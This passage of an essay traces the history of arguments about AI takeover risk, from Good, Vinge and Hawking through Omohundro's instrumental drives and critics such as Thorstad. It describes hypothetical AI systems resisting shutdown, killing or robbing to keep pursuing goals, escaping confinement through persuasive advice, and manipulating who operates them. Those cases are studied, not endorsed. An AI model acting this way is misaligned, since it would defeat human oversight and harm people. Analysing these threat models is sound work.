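The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth has a small gap, because a machine could be better than any single engineer and still worse than the team of a thousand engineers who built it.

The argument depends on its fifth step, which assumes that every gain in intelligence brings enough extra skill at design to produce another gain of similar size, with no limit nearby. A series of improvements isn't enough, because the gains could shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the next gains 10 points, the one after that 5, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none reaches 120.

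In 1965 Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An earlier version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), was more careful about the premise. It proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a little more money people could build "the baby Newton", educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses. But he considered it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, though he gave no real argument for those odds. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

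Good made the machine's docility a condition of his conclusion, and nothing in the earlier steps makes docility likely or unlikely, so the argument isn't a warning by itself. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in a biographical note from 1998, which the writer James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

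### What Good owed to science fiction

Right after the proviso about docility, Good remarked that people seldom made "this point" outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He could have meant the point about control or the whole argument. Either way, he was saying that science-fiction writers had made it first, but he did not say that he learned it from them.

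Good's earlier writings suggest that he reached the idea mostly through technical work. The notes to his 1962 chapter cite Turing, checkers programs and early artificial neural networks, but no fiction. For the word "explosive" he referred readers to a 1951 statistics journal and to a report he had written for IBM in 1959. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes the IBM report. In it, Good already described the explosion and the possibility that machines would exterminate humanity, and wrote that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". The report contains every important part of the 1965 paragraph except the praise for science fiction.

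Good could have picked up the idea from colleagues. According to the obituary *Professor Jack Good*, he and his fellow codebreaker Donald Michie were already fantasising in the later years of the war about machines that could learn. In a 1949 lecture that Muehlhauser also quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann said that automata above a critical level of complexity could produce others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive".

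But the idea had also appeared in magazines. Muehlhauser's references include "The Last Evolution" (1932), a story by John W. Campbell in which machines outgrow people and build their own successors. Good was fifteen when it came out. It is not known whether he read it or something like it, and a technical paper would not have cited it. A story might have started him thinking, and he might then have developed the idea through technical work. Publicity is the least likely explanation for his remark, because he published it in *Advances in Computers*, a series for specialists, where praise for science fiction was more likely to meet with disapproval than to attract readers.

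### From the scientists to the screen

Ideas may also have passed from scientists to novelists. In 1962 Good imagined that America and Russia would each build one of these machines, and that the two would make contact, possibly by satellite, and decide to merge. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government. Four years later D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, in which an American and a Soviet computer link up and enslave everybody. The two scenarios are strikingly similar, but the Cold War could easily have suggested the same plot to a novelist who had never heard of Good.

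Film-makers and scientists did talk during the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, reports that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good, and other sources agree, though they differ on when. *In Memoriam* (2009), from Virginia Tech, where Good taught statistics, says he went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise on scientific questions. A post from the university's library says he consulted on the film before he moved to America that year, and adds that HAL "presumably owed much" to Good's mind. The date matters because Kubrick shot the astronauts' scenes in England in 1966, when Good was working in Oxford. Advice given in Hollywood a year later would have come too late for most of what HAL does.

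IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Arthur C. Clarke mentioned Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, to explain how HAL thinks. In the novel, the two men discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial neural networks automatically. The real Good and Minsky had not done this, but their names made HAL more believable.

Minsky also advised Kubrick. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. He is therefore very unlikely to have suggested that HAL should kill the crew. Kubrick seems to have wanted experts to make the machine plausible, while he and Clarke handled the drama.

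Good returned to the question of switching off a machine in 1970, two years after audiences had watched an astronaut disconnect HAL. Muehlhauser quotes his explanation of why cutting the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good may have been thinking of the film he had worked on, though nothing in the passage shows it, and his scenario is very different from HAL's murders aboard a spaceship. He openly wanted publicity for the problem and proposed an association to discuss safeguards. He hoped people would have discussed them thoroughly by 1980.

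### Vinge and Warwick

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a "singularity" because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. Like Good, he expected an intelligence explosion.

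Fiction is a much more likely source for Vinge's ideas than for Turing's or Good's. Nine of the thirty entries in Vinge's source list are novels or stories, two of them his own. He suggested that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, were perhaps the first to feel the problem, because they ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He later described hitting that wall himself. In 1966 he had published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, and he proposed a sequel about a human with the same advantage. Campbell, by then a magazine editor, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. If Vinge remembered this correctly, his idea that the actions of a superhuman intelligence would be hard to predict came more from trying to write fiction than from reading it.

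Vinge also took proposed remedies from fiction, but rejected them for reasons that readers can assess without knowing the stories. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* has a law against machines that imitate the human mind. Vinge replied that every advance in automation gives such an advantage in business and war that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He thought rules like Asimov's Laws, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals. He also thought physical confinement would fail, because a mind that ran a million times faster than its jailers would have years of its own time to think of "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

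When Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, he cut the two sentences about science fiction. He also objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. That is a fair criticism of the 1965 paragraph but not of the IBM report, where Good had written about extermination.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, wrote the warning that reads most like a story. His *March of the Machines* (1997), with the British subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, includes a chapter set in 2050, when machines are in charge and keep humans for labour. Warwick argues that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, that machines will probably become more intelligent than humans, and that machines will then dominate. It is doubtful that greater intelligence generally brings dominance, since the cleverest people seldom run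 countries. Warwick also gives no particular reason why a machine would want power. His laboratory had small wheeled robots that learned to move around without bumping into things. They are some evidence that machines can learn, but very little evidence for his prediction that machines will rule.

The scenario for 2050 illustrates the argument, but publicity is also an obvious motive, since the scenario appears in a popular book with that subtitle. A few years later Warwick wrote an essay for the website of *The Matrix* that treated the film as a guide to a possible future. None of this shows where he first got the idea. His book came out two years before *The Matrix*, so that film can't have been the source, but *The Terminator* could have been.

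## What Stephen Hawking said, and his argument

A year before Warwick's book came out, Stephen Hawking said in a lecture that machines might eventually replace life based on DNA, and he didn't sound especially worried. Hawking was a Cambridge physicist who had shown that black holes should give off radiation, and *A Brief History of Time* had made him a celebrity. He had lost his voice to motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. He kept an enormous archive of his speeches and answers and reused them freely, which made sense because he wrote so slowly. The same sentences turn up years apart, sometimes about different subjects.

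### Improved humans and self-designing machines

In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) divided evolution into phases. Natural selection ran for about three and a half billion years and produced people. In the last ten thousand years human DNA has hardly changed, but people have passed on more and more knowledge through language and books. He thought people would next rewrite their own genes, and that governments would forbid this but somebody would do it anyway. Unimproved humans, he wrote, "won't be able to compete" with the improved ones, who would keep improving themselves "at an ever-increasing rate".

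Hawking brought machines into the lecture because humans don't live long enough to travel between stars. It would be easier, he said, to send machines that could land on a planet, mine it and build more machines. He called these a new form of life, which could design itself and could replace DNA-based life, just as DNA may have replaced an earlier form of life. He presented this as natural history, and the dangers he stressed were nuclear war, engineered viruses, the greenhouse effect and human aggression.

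According to Physics World's *Stephen Hawking goes to Washington* (1998), Hawking said at the White House in March 1998 that he didn't believe in futures like *Star Trek*'s, where people have stayed essentially the same for 400 years. In the text of the lecture, *Science in the Next Millennium*, he conceded that computers showed "no sign of intelligence" and were less complex than an earthworm's brain, but noted that their speed and complexity doubled every 18 months. He argued that if complicated molecules can make humans intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently, and those computers could presumably design better ones. He expected little of this within a hundred years.

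In 2001 the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking whether robots with superior intelligence or a genetically engineered super-race were more likely to succeed mankind. Newspapers then reported that he wanted people to modify their DNA to stop machines from taking over the world. Amara Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained his original words for the website KurzweilAI.net. He had said that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because the effect of a change takes about 18 years to appear, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He called for urgent work on a direct connection between brains and computers.

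*Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), a *Daily Telegraph* interview from that October, contains the same answer in full. "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over," Hawking said, and people needed the connection so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. The newspapers had misreported the interview, but their version was close to what he had said at the White House, where he thought biological systems would have to become more complex to keep ahead of electronic ones. He didn't explain why he had become so much more worried since then.

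### A film, a comedian and a new speech program

*Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent on 1 May 2014, had four authors, although its headline named only Hawking. He wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They began with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever.

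The article begins with the potential benefits of AI, including an end to war, disease and poverty. It then discusses autonomous weapons, economic disruption and machines that could outwit financial markets and political leaders. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared the situation to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would just reply that we'll leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI.

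Hawking and his co-authors now proposed research as the remedy, rather than a link between brains and computers. They complained that hardly anyone did serious work on the problem outside four non-profit institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to one of these, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*. A reader might therefore discount the plea for research slightly, though these ties have no bearing on whether the machines are dangerous.

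In June the comedian John Oliver quoted the article to Hawking on his HBO show and asked whether it was a scientific argument or "the pitch for an amazing movie". In Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, Hawking answers that AI could become a real danger in the not-too-distant future by improving itself and outsmarting everyone. Oliver asks why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot, and Hawking replies, "You would lose." When Oliver suggests unplugging it, Hawking tells a story in which scientists build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. It replies "There is now", and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn the computer off.

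The story is almost the same as Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a science-fiction tale of about a page in which an engineer connects all the computers of ninety-six billion planets. His colleague asks the same question and gets the same answer. When the engineer leaps for the switch, lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Hawking left out the planets, the victim and Brown's name, and perhaps he knew the story only as a joke. The story is a good reply to a comedian, but it doesn't explain why a real computer would be hard to switch off.

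Hawking said his most famous sentence that December, while demonstrating a new speech system. Intel had built it with help from SwiftKey, a British company whose software learned how he wrote and suggested the next word. According to BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about this system. He said the primitive AI developed so far had been very useful, but "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He expected such an AI to escape human direction and keep improving its own design "at an ever increasing rate". Humans evolve too slowly, he said, so they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

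Hawking had used most of these phrases in 1996 about genetically improved people. He now applied them to machines improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate, and said the whole human race couldn't compete with them.

He repeated the comparison between 18 years and 18 months to the *Financial Times*, nearly word for word. *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* adds that he wanted people to settle on other planets, because he thought a disaster on Earth was nearly certain over the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. A colony might well save humanity from a nuclear war or an engineered virus. But it's hard to see how it would help against a superintelligence, since Hawking had argued in 1996 that machines would cross space more easily than people. He seems, though, to have meant the colonies as protection against disasters in general.

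### "The Terminator Conversation" and the last statements

In January 2015 Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter on AI drafted by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on existential risks. The letter called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and contained the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Later that year, according to Manchester University's *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, he told a conference in London that computers would overtake humans within 100 years, and that people would need to make sure the computers' goals were aligned with their own.

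Hawking gave his clearest account of the danger in answers to the public on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted that October in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI wrote that his classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation". He would tell his students that the media exaggerated the dangers. He told them that software has no motives, sentience or evil morality, and that the real danger was that AI, like any complex code nobody fully understands, behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. He asked Hawking whether this view was naive.

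Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He compared it to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but will still drown them if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded.

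Hawking and the teacher agreed less than Hawking's friendly reply suggests. The teacher worried about software that goes wrong in a rare case nobody tested. In Hawking's example, the dam works exactly as its builders intended, and the ants drown because nobody included them in the plan. The teacher also mentioned software that ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote for it, which is close to Hawking's point, but regarded this as an ordinary engineering problem.

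A biologist raised a harder objection, asking why a machine that never evolved would compete for resources. Living things do so because natural selection favoured those that reproduced most. Hawking accepted that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the idea that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both would help it achieve that goal. The objection does count against Hawking's earlier statement to the BBC that people "couldn't compete" with AI, because he hadn't explained why they would be competing.

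He also warned readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. He had been much more definite in London, though his prediction there doesn't strictly contradict this warning, since a hundred years is longer than most lifetimes. When someone asked about unemployment, he said machines could give everyone a life of leisure if people shared the wealth, but that the trend was towards greater inequality.

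In October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* contains his full speech, much of which is about AI's benefits. He said AI might end disease and poverty and even undo some of the damage from industrialisation. The dangers he listed included autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". He added that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. One can read this as a description of misaligned goals, but the wording was odd, since he had told the public a year earlier not to think of AI as malicious.

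By November 2017 he sounded gloomier again. Deccan Chronicle's *Artificial Intelligence could completely replace humans* quotes him as fearing that AI might replace people altogether. He said that if people design computer viruses, someone will design AI that improves and copies itself, and that this would be a new form of life. In his 1996 lecture he had already counted computer viruses as life and assumed that someone would eventually do whatever was technically possible.

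Hawking died in March 2018, and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October. The publisher explains in a note that the book draws on his archive and that colleagues, family and his estate completed it. In the chapter on AI, Hawking (2018) repeats much of the 2014 article, the BBC warning, several Reddit answers and parts of the Cambridge speech. One of his critics, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, had told the BBC that we can't know whether AI will infinitely help us, ignore and sideline us, or conceivably destroy us. The next chapter presents nearly the same sentence as Hawking's own. Nobody outside the project can say whether he or an editor put it there.

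Hawking is also more optimistic about work in the book than he had been on Reddit, writing that automation may bring "both great prosperity and equality". He was still thinking about genetically improved humans, and World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) put them ahead of the machines. In September 2022, the publisher reissued the AI chapter as a short paperback, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (Hawking, 2022).

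### The argument and the replies to it

Put together from these statements, Hawking's argument has four steps:

1. No law of physics prevents a machine from being more intelligent than a human brain.
2. A machine that was better than people at designing AI could redesign itself, and the improvements would come faster and faster.
3. Humans could not keep up, because biological evolution is slow.
4. A superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, so it would harm people if its goals conflicted with theirs, even without any malice.

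Hawking defended the claim about physics in several ways, some much better than others. The 2014 article says that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than brains do. This is hard to deny. Brains had to grow from living cells, fit through a birth canal and run on food, so it would be surprising if evolution had produced the best possible design. But the claim shows only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone will work out how to build it or that it would be a computer of the kind we have now.

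The version in *Brief Answers* is weaker. Hawking says that a computer works much like an earthworm's brain, and that evolution rules out any qualitative difference between the worm's brain and a human's. He concludes that computers can match human intelligence or exceed it. The claim about evolution is doubtful, since many small changes can add up to a difference in kind. In 1996 Hawking himself called the development of language a critical stage, as important as the development of DNA.

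Mark Bishop, a professor at Goldsmiths in London, thinks computers will never have all the abilities of a human mind. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, his reply to the BBC interview, he gives three reasons:

- Computers don't understand anything. The philosopher John Searle made this point with his "Chinese Room", in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing a word of the language.
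- They aren't conscious. Bishop argues that if running a program made a robot conscious, there would have to be consciousness everywhere, even in his cup of tea, and he thinks this is absurd.
- They lack mathematical insight. The physicist Roger Penrose, with whom Hawking had worked on the origin of the universe, argued that mathematicians find some of their proofs in a way that no program could reproduce.

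Even if Bishop is right about understanding and consciousness, Hawking's argument still holds, because a machine could outmanoeuvre people without feeling or understanding anything in Searle's sense. The planning program at the imaginary port needed neither. Penrose's claim is a stronger objection because it concerns what computers can do. But it is highly controversial, and to undermine Hawking's argument it would have to apply to the skills a machine needs to design better AI. It also doesn't contradict the claim about physics. If brains rely on some process that no computer can imitate, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same process.

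Bishop agrees with Hawking more than his opening suggests. He thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence without becoming more intelligent than people, because poorly designed autonomous weapons might escalate a conflict into a catastrophe. He calls this "artificial stupidity".

The idea that self-improvement would accelerate comes from Good, as is acknowledged in the 2014 article, and Hawking added nothing to Good's case for it. Neither man ruled out that the gains could shrink from one round of improvement to the next.

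Carpenter's reply to the BBC was mostly about timing. He said people were a long way from having the computing power or the algorithms for full AI, and would remain in charge "for a decently long time". But he expected full AI in the next few decades, which is if anything sooner than Hawking's hundred years. He didn't claim to know what would happen once machines exceeded human intelligence, but he was betting that it would be good.

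Hawking never worked out the numbers in his comparison between genes and computers. If computers double in speed and memory every 18 months, they would double 12 times in the 18 years it takes the first genetically improved children to grow up and their parents to see whether the change worked. Computers would then be 2¹², or 4,096, times as fast, with 4,096 times the memory. After a second generation, the factor would be nearly 17 million. Bishop gives the doubling time as two years, which makes nine doublings and a factor of 512, still far more than anyone could hope for from one round of genetic engineering.

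However, these figures measure speed and memory, not intelligence. A calculator that runs 4,096 times as fast still only does arithmetic. Suppose a chess program checks every possible line of play. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work, two moves about 1,225 times, and three moves about 42,875 times. Eighteen years of doubling would therefore let the program look only two moves further ahead, one for each player. A programmer who found a better way to decide which lines to ignore could gain more than that on the old computer.

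Hawking told the White House audience that computers had speed but no intelligence. He thought greater complexity would make them intelligent, but a complicated circuit can be useless. The comparison shows that hardware may stop being the obstacle quite soon, but even then someone still has to discover what to do with it. It was still reasonable to watch computing power, because increases in it turned out to matter a great deal to the methods behind later AI.

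Hawking's own 1996 lecture raises another difficulty for his argument. In it he said that human progress over the last ten thousand years owed almost nothing to genes and almost everything to knowledge that people wrote down and passed on. If so, the speed at which human DNA changes is a misleading measure of people's ability to keep up, because they could use new tools, including AI. Hawking answered this in the same lecture by saying that the brains that must handle all this knowledge still evolve at the old pace. People might therefore own wonderful machines but no longer be able to follow what the machines were doing.

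Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with their machines, agreed with Hawking about the speed of computers. *Hawking on AI dominance* (Angelica, 2001) contains Kurzweil's reply to the first, inaccurate reports. He called genetic engineering "absurdly slow", because machines would surpass humans before the first engineered generation had grown up. Electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons, he wrote, and no change to DNA could make up for that. He had long recommended linking brains to computers, but he thought even this would keep people level with machines for only a couple of extra decades, until the middle of the century, after which almost all of a combined mind would be machine.

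Unlike Hawking, Kurzweil didn't mind the prospect of machines superseding humans. He thought machine intelligence would derive from human intelligence and so would be the next step in human civilisation. Whether humans would really be superseded in that case depends on what one wants to survive. Someone who cares most about human knowledge continuing might accept machines as successors, but someone who wants humans themselves to survive might not be consoled that the machines had learned from them. Kurzweil admitted that people would have to shape the machines to reflect human values, and that they hadn't agreed on what those values were.

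In 2001 and in the BBC interview, Hawking went straight from machines becoming cleverer than people to people losing their place. But being outclassed isn't a harm in itself. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for years, and people still play chess. His anthill analogy fills this gap by showing how a far more capable agent can destroy others just by pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them.

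Hawking's argument doesn't show how likely a machine takeover is. In his analogy, people building a dam drown ants because they don't care about them, but a machine might care about people if its designers knew how to make it do so. Hawking said that finding out how might take decades, but didn't explain why it is difficult. Omohundro's point gives more reason to expect conflict, since machines with all sorts of goals would seek the same resources that people need. Yet a machine with good goals would also try to survive so that it could keep pursuing them, and people might be glad that it did. Hawking's conclusion is therefore that people are in trouble if a superintelligence has the wrong goals. That justifies research, which is what he mostly asked for after 2014, but doesn't establish that the human race will end.

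Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who had advised the makers of *Ex Machina*, also took a less gloomy view. Royston Ingram, who reported this for the college, did not say which part of the argument Shanahan rejected.

### Whether it matters that he was not an AI researcher

Critics often objected that Hawking was a physicist speaking outside his field. The opinion piece *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (Mind Matters, 2018) has a subtitle about whether "chasing fame" can substitute for deep knowledge. It quotes the science writer Michael Brooks, who found the remarks on AI in Hawking's last book "curiously prosaic". The physicist Kip Thorne, Hawking's friend for more than fifty years, made the point more gently in his introduction to that book. He wrote that Hawking's answers to six of its ten questions were deeply rooted in his science, but that his answers to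 the other four, including the one about AI, could not be.

The objection is strong wherever Hawking asserted something without arguing for it. When he said that computers would overtake humans within a hundred years, the only argument he gave that a reader could check was the doubling of computer power, and his expertise didn't make the prediction more likely to be true. The same goes for his guess that AI might develop a will of its own.

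The objection that Hawking was not an AI expert has much less force against his argument as a whole. His claim that no physical law prevents machines from surpassing the human brain is about physics, where he was as well qualified as anyone. The other steps came from people who had worked on computers, and he often named them. Russell, who co-signed the 2014 article, was an AI researcher. The experts who replied to Hawking also disagreed with each other. Carpenter expected full AI within decades, while Bishop thought that computers would never match the whole of the human mind. Someone who listened only to experts would still have to choose between them by looking at their arguments.

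Brooks makes a different complaint. A warning can be prosaic and still be correct, and this one was bound to sound stale by 2018 because Hawking had been repeating it in much the same words for years.

### What he owed to fiction

Hawking talked about science fiction frequently, often to disagree with it. He opened the White House lecture with a clip of his appearance on *Star Trek*, then complained that nearly all visions of the future since H. G. Wells showed a society that had stopped changing. He expected both people and machines to keep becoming more complex. His point was about fiction in general, and he could have reached it without a story about a machine takeover.

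Hawking warned of a computer takeover 13 years before *Transcendence* came out, and described self-designing machines five years before that, so the film wasn't his source. The article used the film to get attention because people were talking about it, but the argument works just as well without the film. For example, *Brief Answers* reuses the passage saying that an explosive transition might go differently "from in the movie", but drops the film's title and refers to "the movies".

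*The Terminator*, an older film, is harder to rule out as an influence, because Hawking mentioned it at the White House in 1998, before the *Focus* interview. But he cited it only as a picture of the barbarism people might descend into, perhaps after a war of their own making, and said nothing about the machines. His argument draws mainly on evolution and the growth of computer power, and has none of the film's distinctive details, such as a defence network that attacks as soon as it "gets smart". Among writers, he most resembles Butler, who also treated machines as the next stage of Darwinian evolution, though nothing in these lectures and interviews indicates that Hawking had read him.

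Some ideas from fiction probably reached Hawking through other scientists. The 2014 article takes the word "singularity" from Vinge, whose idea came partly from the sequel that Campbell rejected.

Hawking relied on fiction most heavily when he talked about switching machines off. In *Brief Answers*, he mentions a report to the European Parliament that wanted every robot to have a kill switch. He remarks that this didn't help the scientists on board with HAL, "but that was fiction. We deal with fact." In the film, disconnecting HAL does eventually work. The chapter ends with the question of whether humans can't always pull the plug. Hawking could have replied from his own Reddit answers that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent this, and that a sufficiently clever one might find a way. Instead, his whole answer is Brown's story again, except that this time the computer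 fuses the plug itself.

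## How the films compare with the risk that researchers describe

Hawking told Brown's joke when he needed to explain why a machine would stop people from switching it off. Steve Omohundro, whom Hawking had cited on Reddit, had already offered a reason that doesn't depend on lightning, hatred or a computer becoming conscious. Omohundro (2008) began by arguing that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care.

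### The chess robot and its plug

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If someone keeps trying, it has a reason to kill them, because its goal includes nothing against murder. It also has reasons to break into computers, since more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, since money would buy chess books and tutoring. It would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess.

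In an invented example, the robot wins ten games a day, and a technician plans to switch it off tonight. If it plays as usual, it wins ten more games. If it spends the day trying to disable the switch, it wins none today but has an even chance of running for another 1,000 days and winning 10,000 games. That averages 5,000 wins, so a machine that simply maximises wins will try to disable the switch.

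If the designers subtracted 6,000 points for any attempt to interfere with the switch, successful or not, the attempt would be worth minus 1,000 points on average, and the robot would play its last ten games instead. But if the robot could run for another 10,000 days, the attempt would gain it 50,000 wins on average, and the same penalty would no longer stop it.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", and means only that a system will act on them unless something contradicts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says they don't follow from "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. His conclusion is also much milder than a prediction that the human race will end. He writes that he has seen no evidence that giving machines good goals is extremely hard, though simple fixes tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

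The philosopher Nick Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do so. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom adds that a machine could be excellent at planning and still not understand moral facts, such as that murder is wrong, or not care about them.

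### Where the films differ

In the films, the machines usually hate or fear people. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, says that in nearly all careful accounts of the risk, the danger is indifference instead. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without anyone wanting it extinct. Hawking made the same point with his example of drowned ants.

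Bostrom traces the mistake to people's habit of attributing human motives to nonhuman things. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently didn't consider why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. Portraying a machine as resenting its makers may be a similar mistake, unless the writer explains where the resentment came from, as Čapek did.

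*Terminator 2* is closer to the researchers' version than its reputation suggests. Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, as Omohundro's argument predicts. However, Omohundro's chess robot protects itself in order to win at chess, whereas the film never explains what goal Skynet's survival would serve. HAL fits better because, in Clarke's novel, it has a mission to complete. Eden counts *2001* among the more rational portrayals, and thinks the sorcerer's apprentice, one of Wiener's examples, is a more compelling warning than "raging terminators".

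The researchers' argument doesn't depend on machines being sentient either. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is made of. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes "AI Can't be Conscious". That may be true, but the argument about the chess robot requires only that it can work out what will happen if someone pulls the plug.

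Software can do harm by moving money, deceiving people and breaking into the computers that run other machines. This answers another objection Yampolskiy lists, that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone. The computer in *Colossus* needed little more than these abilities to take over. The robots in other films are still relevant, because somebody has to keep the power stations running, as Butler saw in 1863. A program that killed everyone before it had robots to do this would soon stop working. A takeover by software would therefore need either human helpers for a long time or, eventually, robots.

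The films differ most from researchers' scenarios in how events unfold. Reese's war lasts for decades, and people can fight in it. In an example that Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours to test its drugs. Nobody declares war, and there are no front lines. Not all researchers expect such speed. Eden reports that accounts of how long superintelligence would take to arrive range from a few hours to several decades.

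A film also needs survivors who might win. A machine far better than people at planning would be unlikely to start a fight it could lose, so most of the hope in the researchers' version lies in what people do before building it. The heroes of *Terminator 2* also try to prevent the machine from being built, by attacking the laboratory. Eden mentions a bad outcome other than extinction, in which a well-meaning machine decides that people would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs. This is close to Williamson's "With Folded Hands".

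### Is the chess robot fiction too?

Someone can understand these differences and still think that the researchers have written another story. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program has no goals of its own, because the goals belong to its programmers. Even if we speak as though it had a goal, that goal has meaning only within the possibilities its programmers gave it to search. More computing power would let the program look further ahead on the board, but it would never consider torturing a grandmaster, because that isn't a chess move.

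This is correct about ordinary chess programs. But the post concedes that a military drone that can kill people, and has also learned chess, might kill its opponent. The danger therefore depends on what actions a system can take, and newer systems can take far more of them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes "language agents", in which a person states an objective in ordinary words, a language model makes a plan, and software carries it out and reports back. If such an agent controls a computer with an internet connection, it can do much of what a person could do at a keyboard.

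Thorstad makes a better objection by separating three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that intelligent agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity for good. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot robs banks because it values only winning at chess. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that a real system's other values would be too weak to prevent it, as the 6,000-point penalty was for the longer-lived robot.

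Thorstad accepts that training may produce slightly wrong goals. A system whose goals gave a little too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. He also thinks the standard examples of badly wrong goals come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to hoard keys and ignore the chests they opened. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

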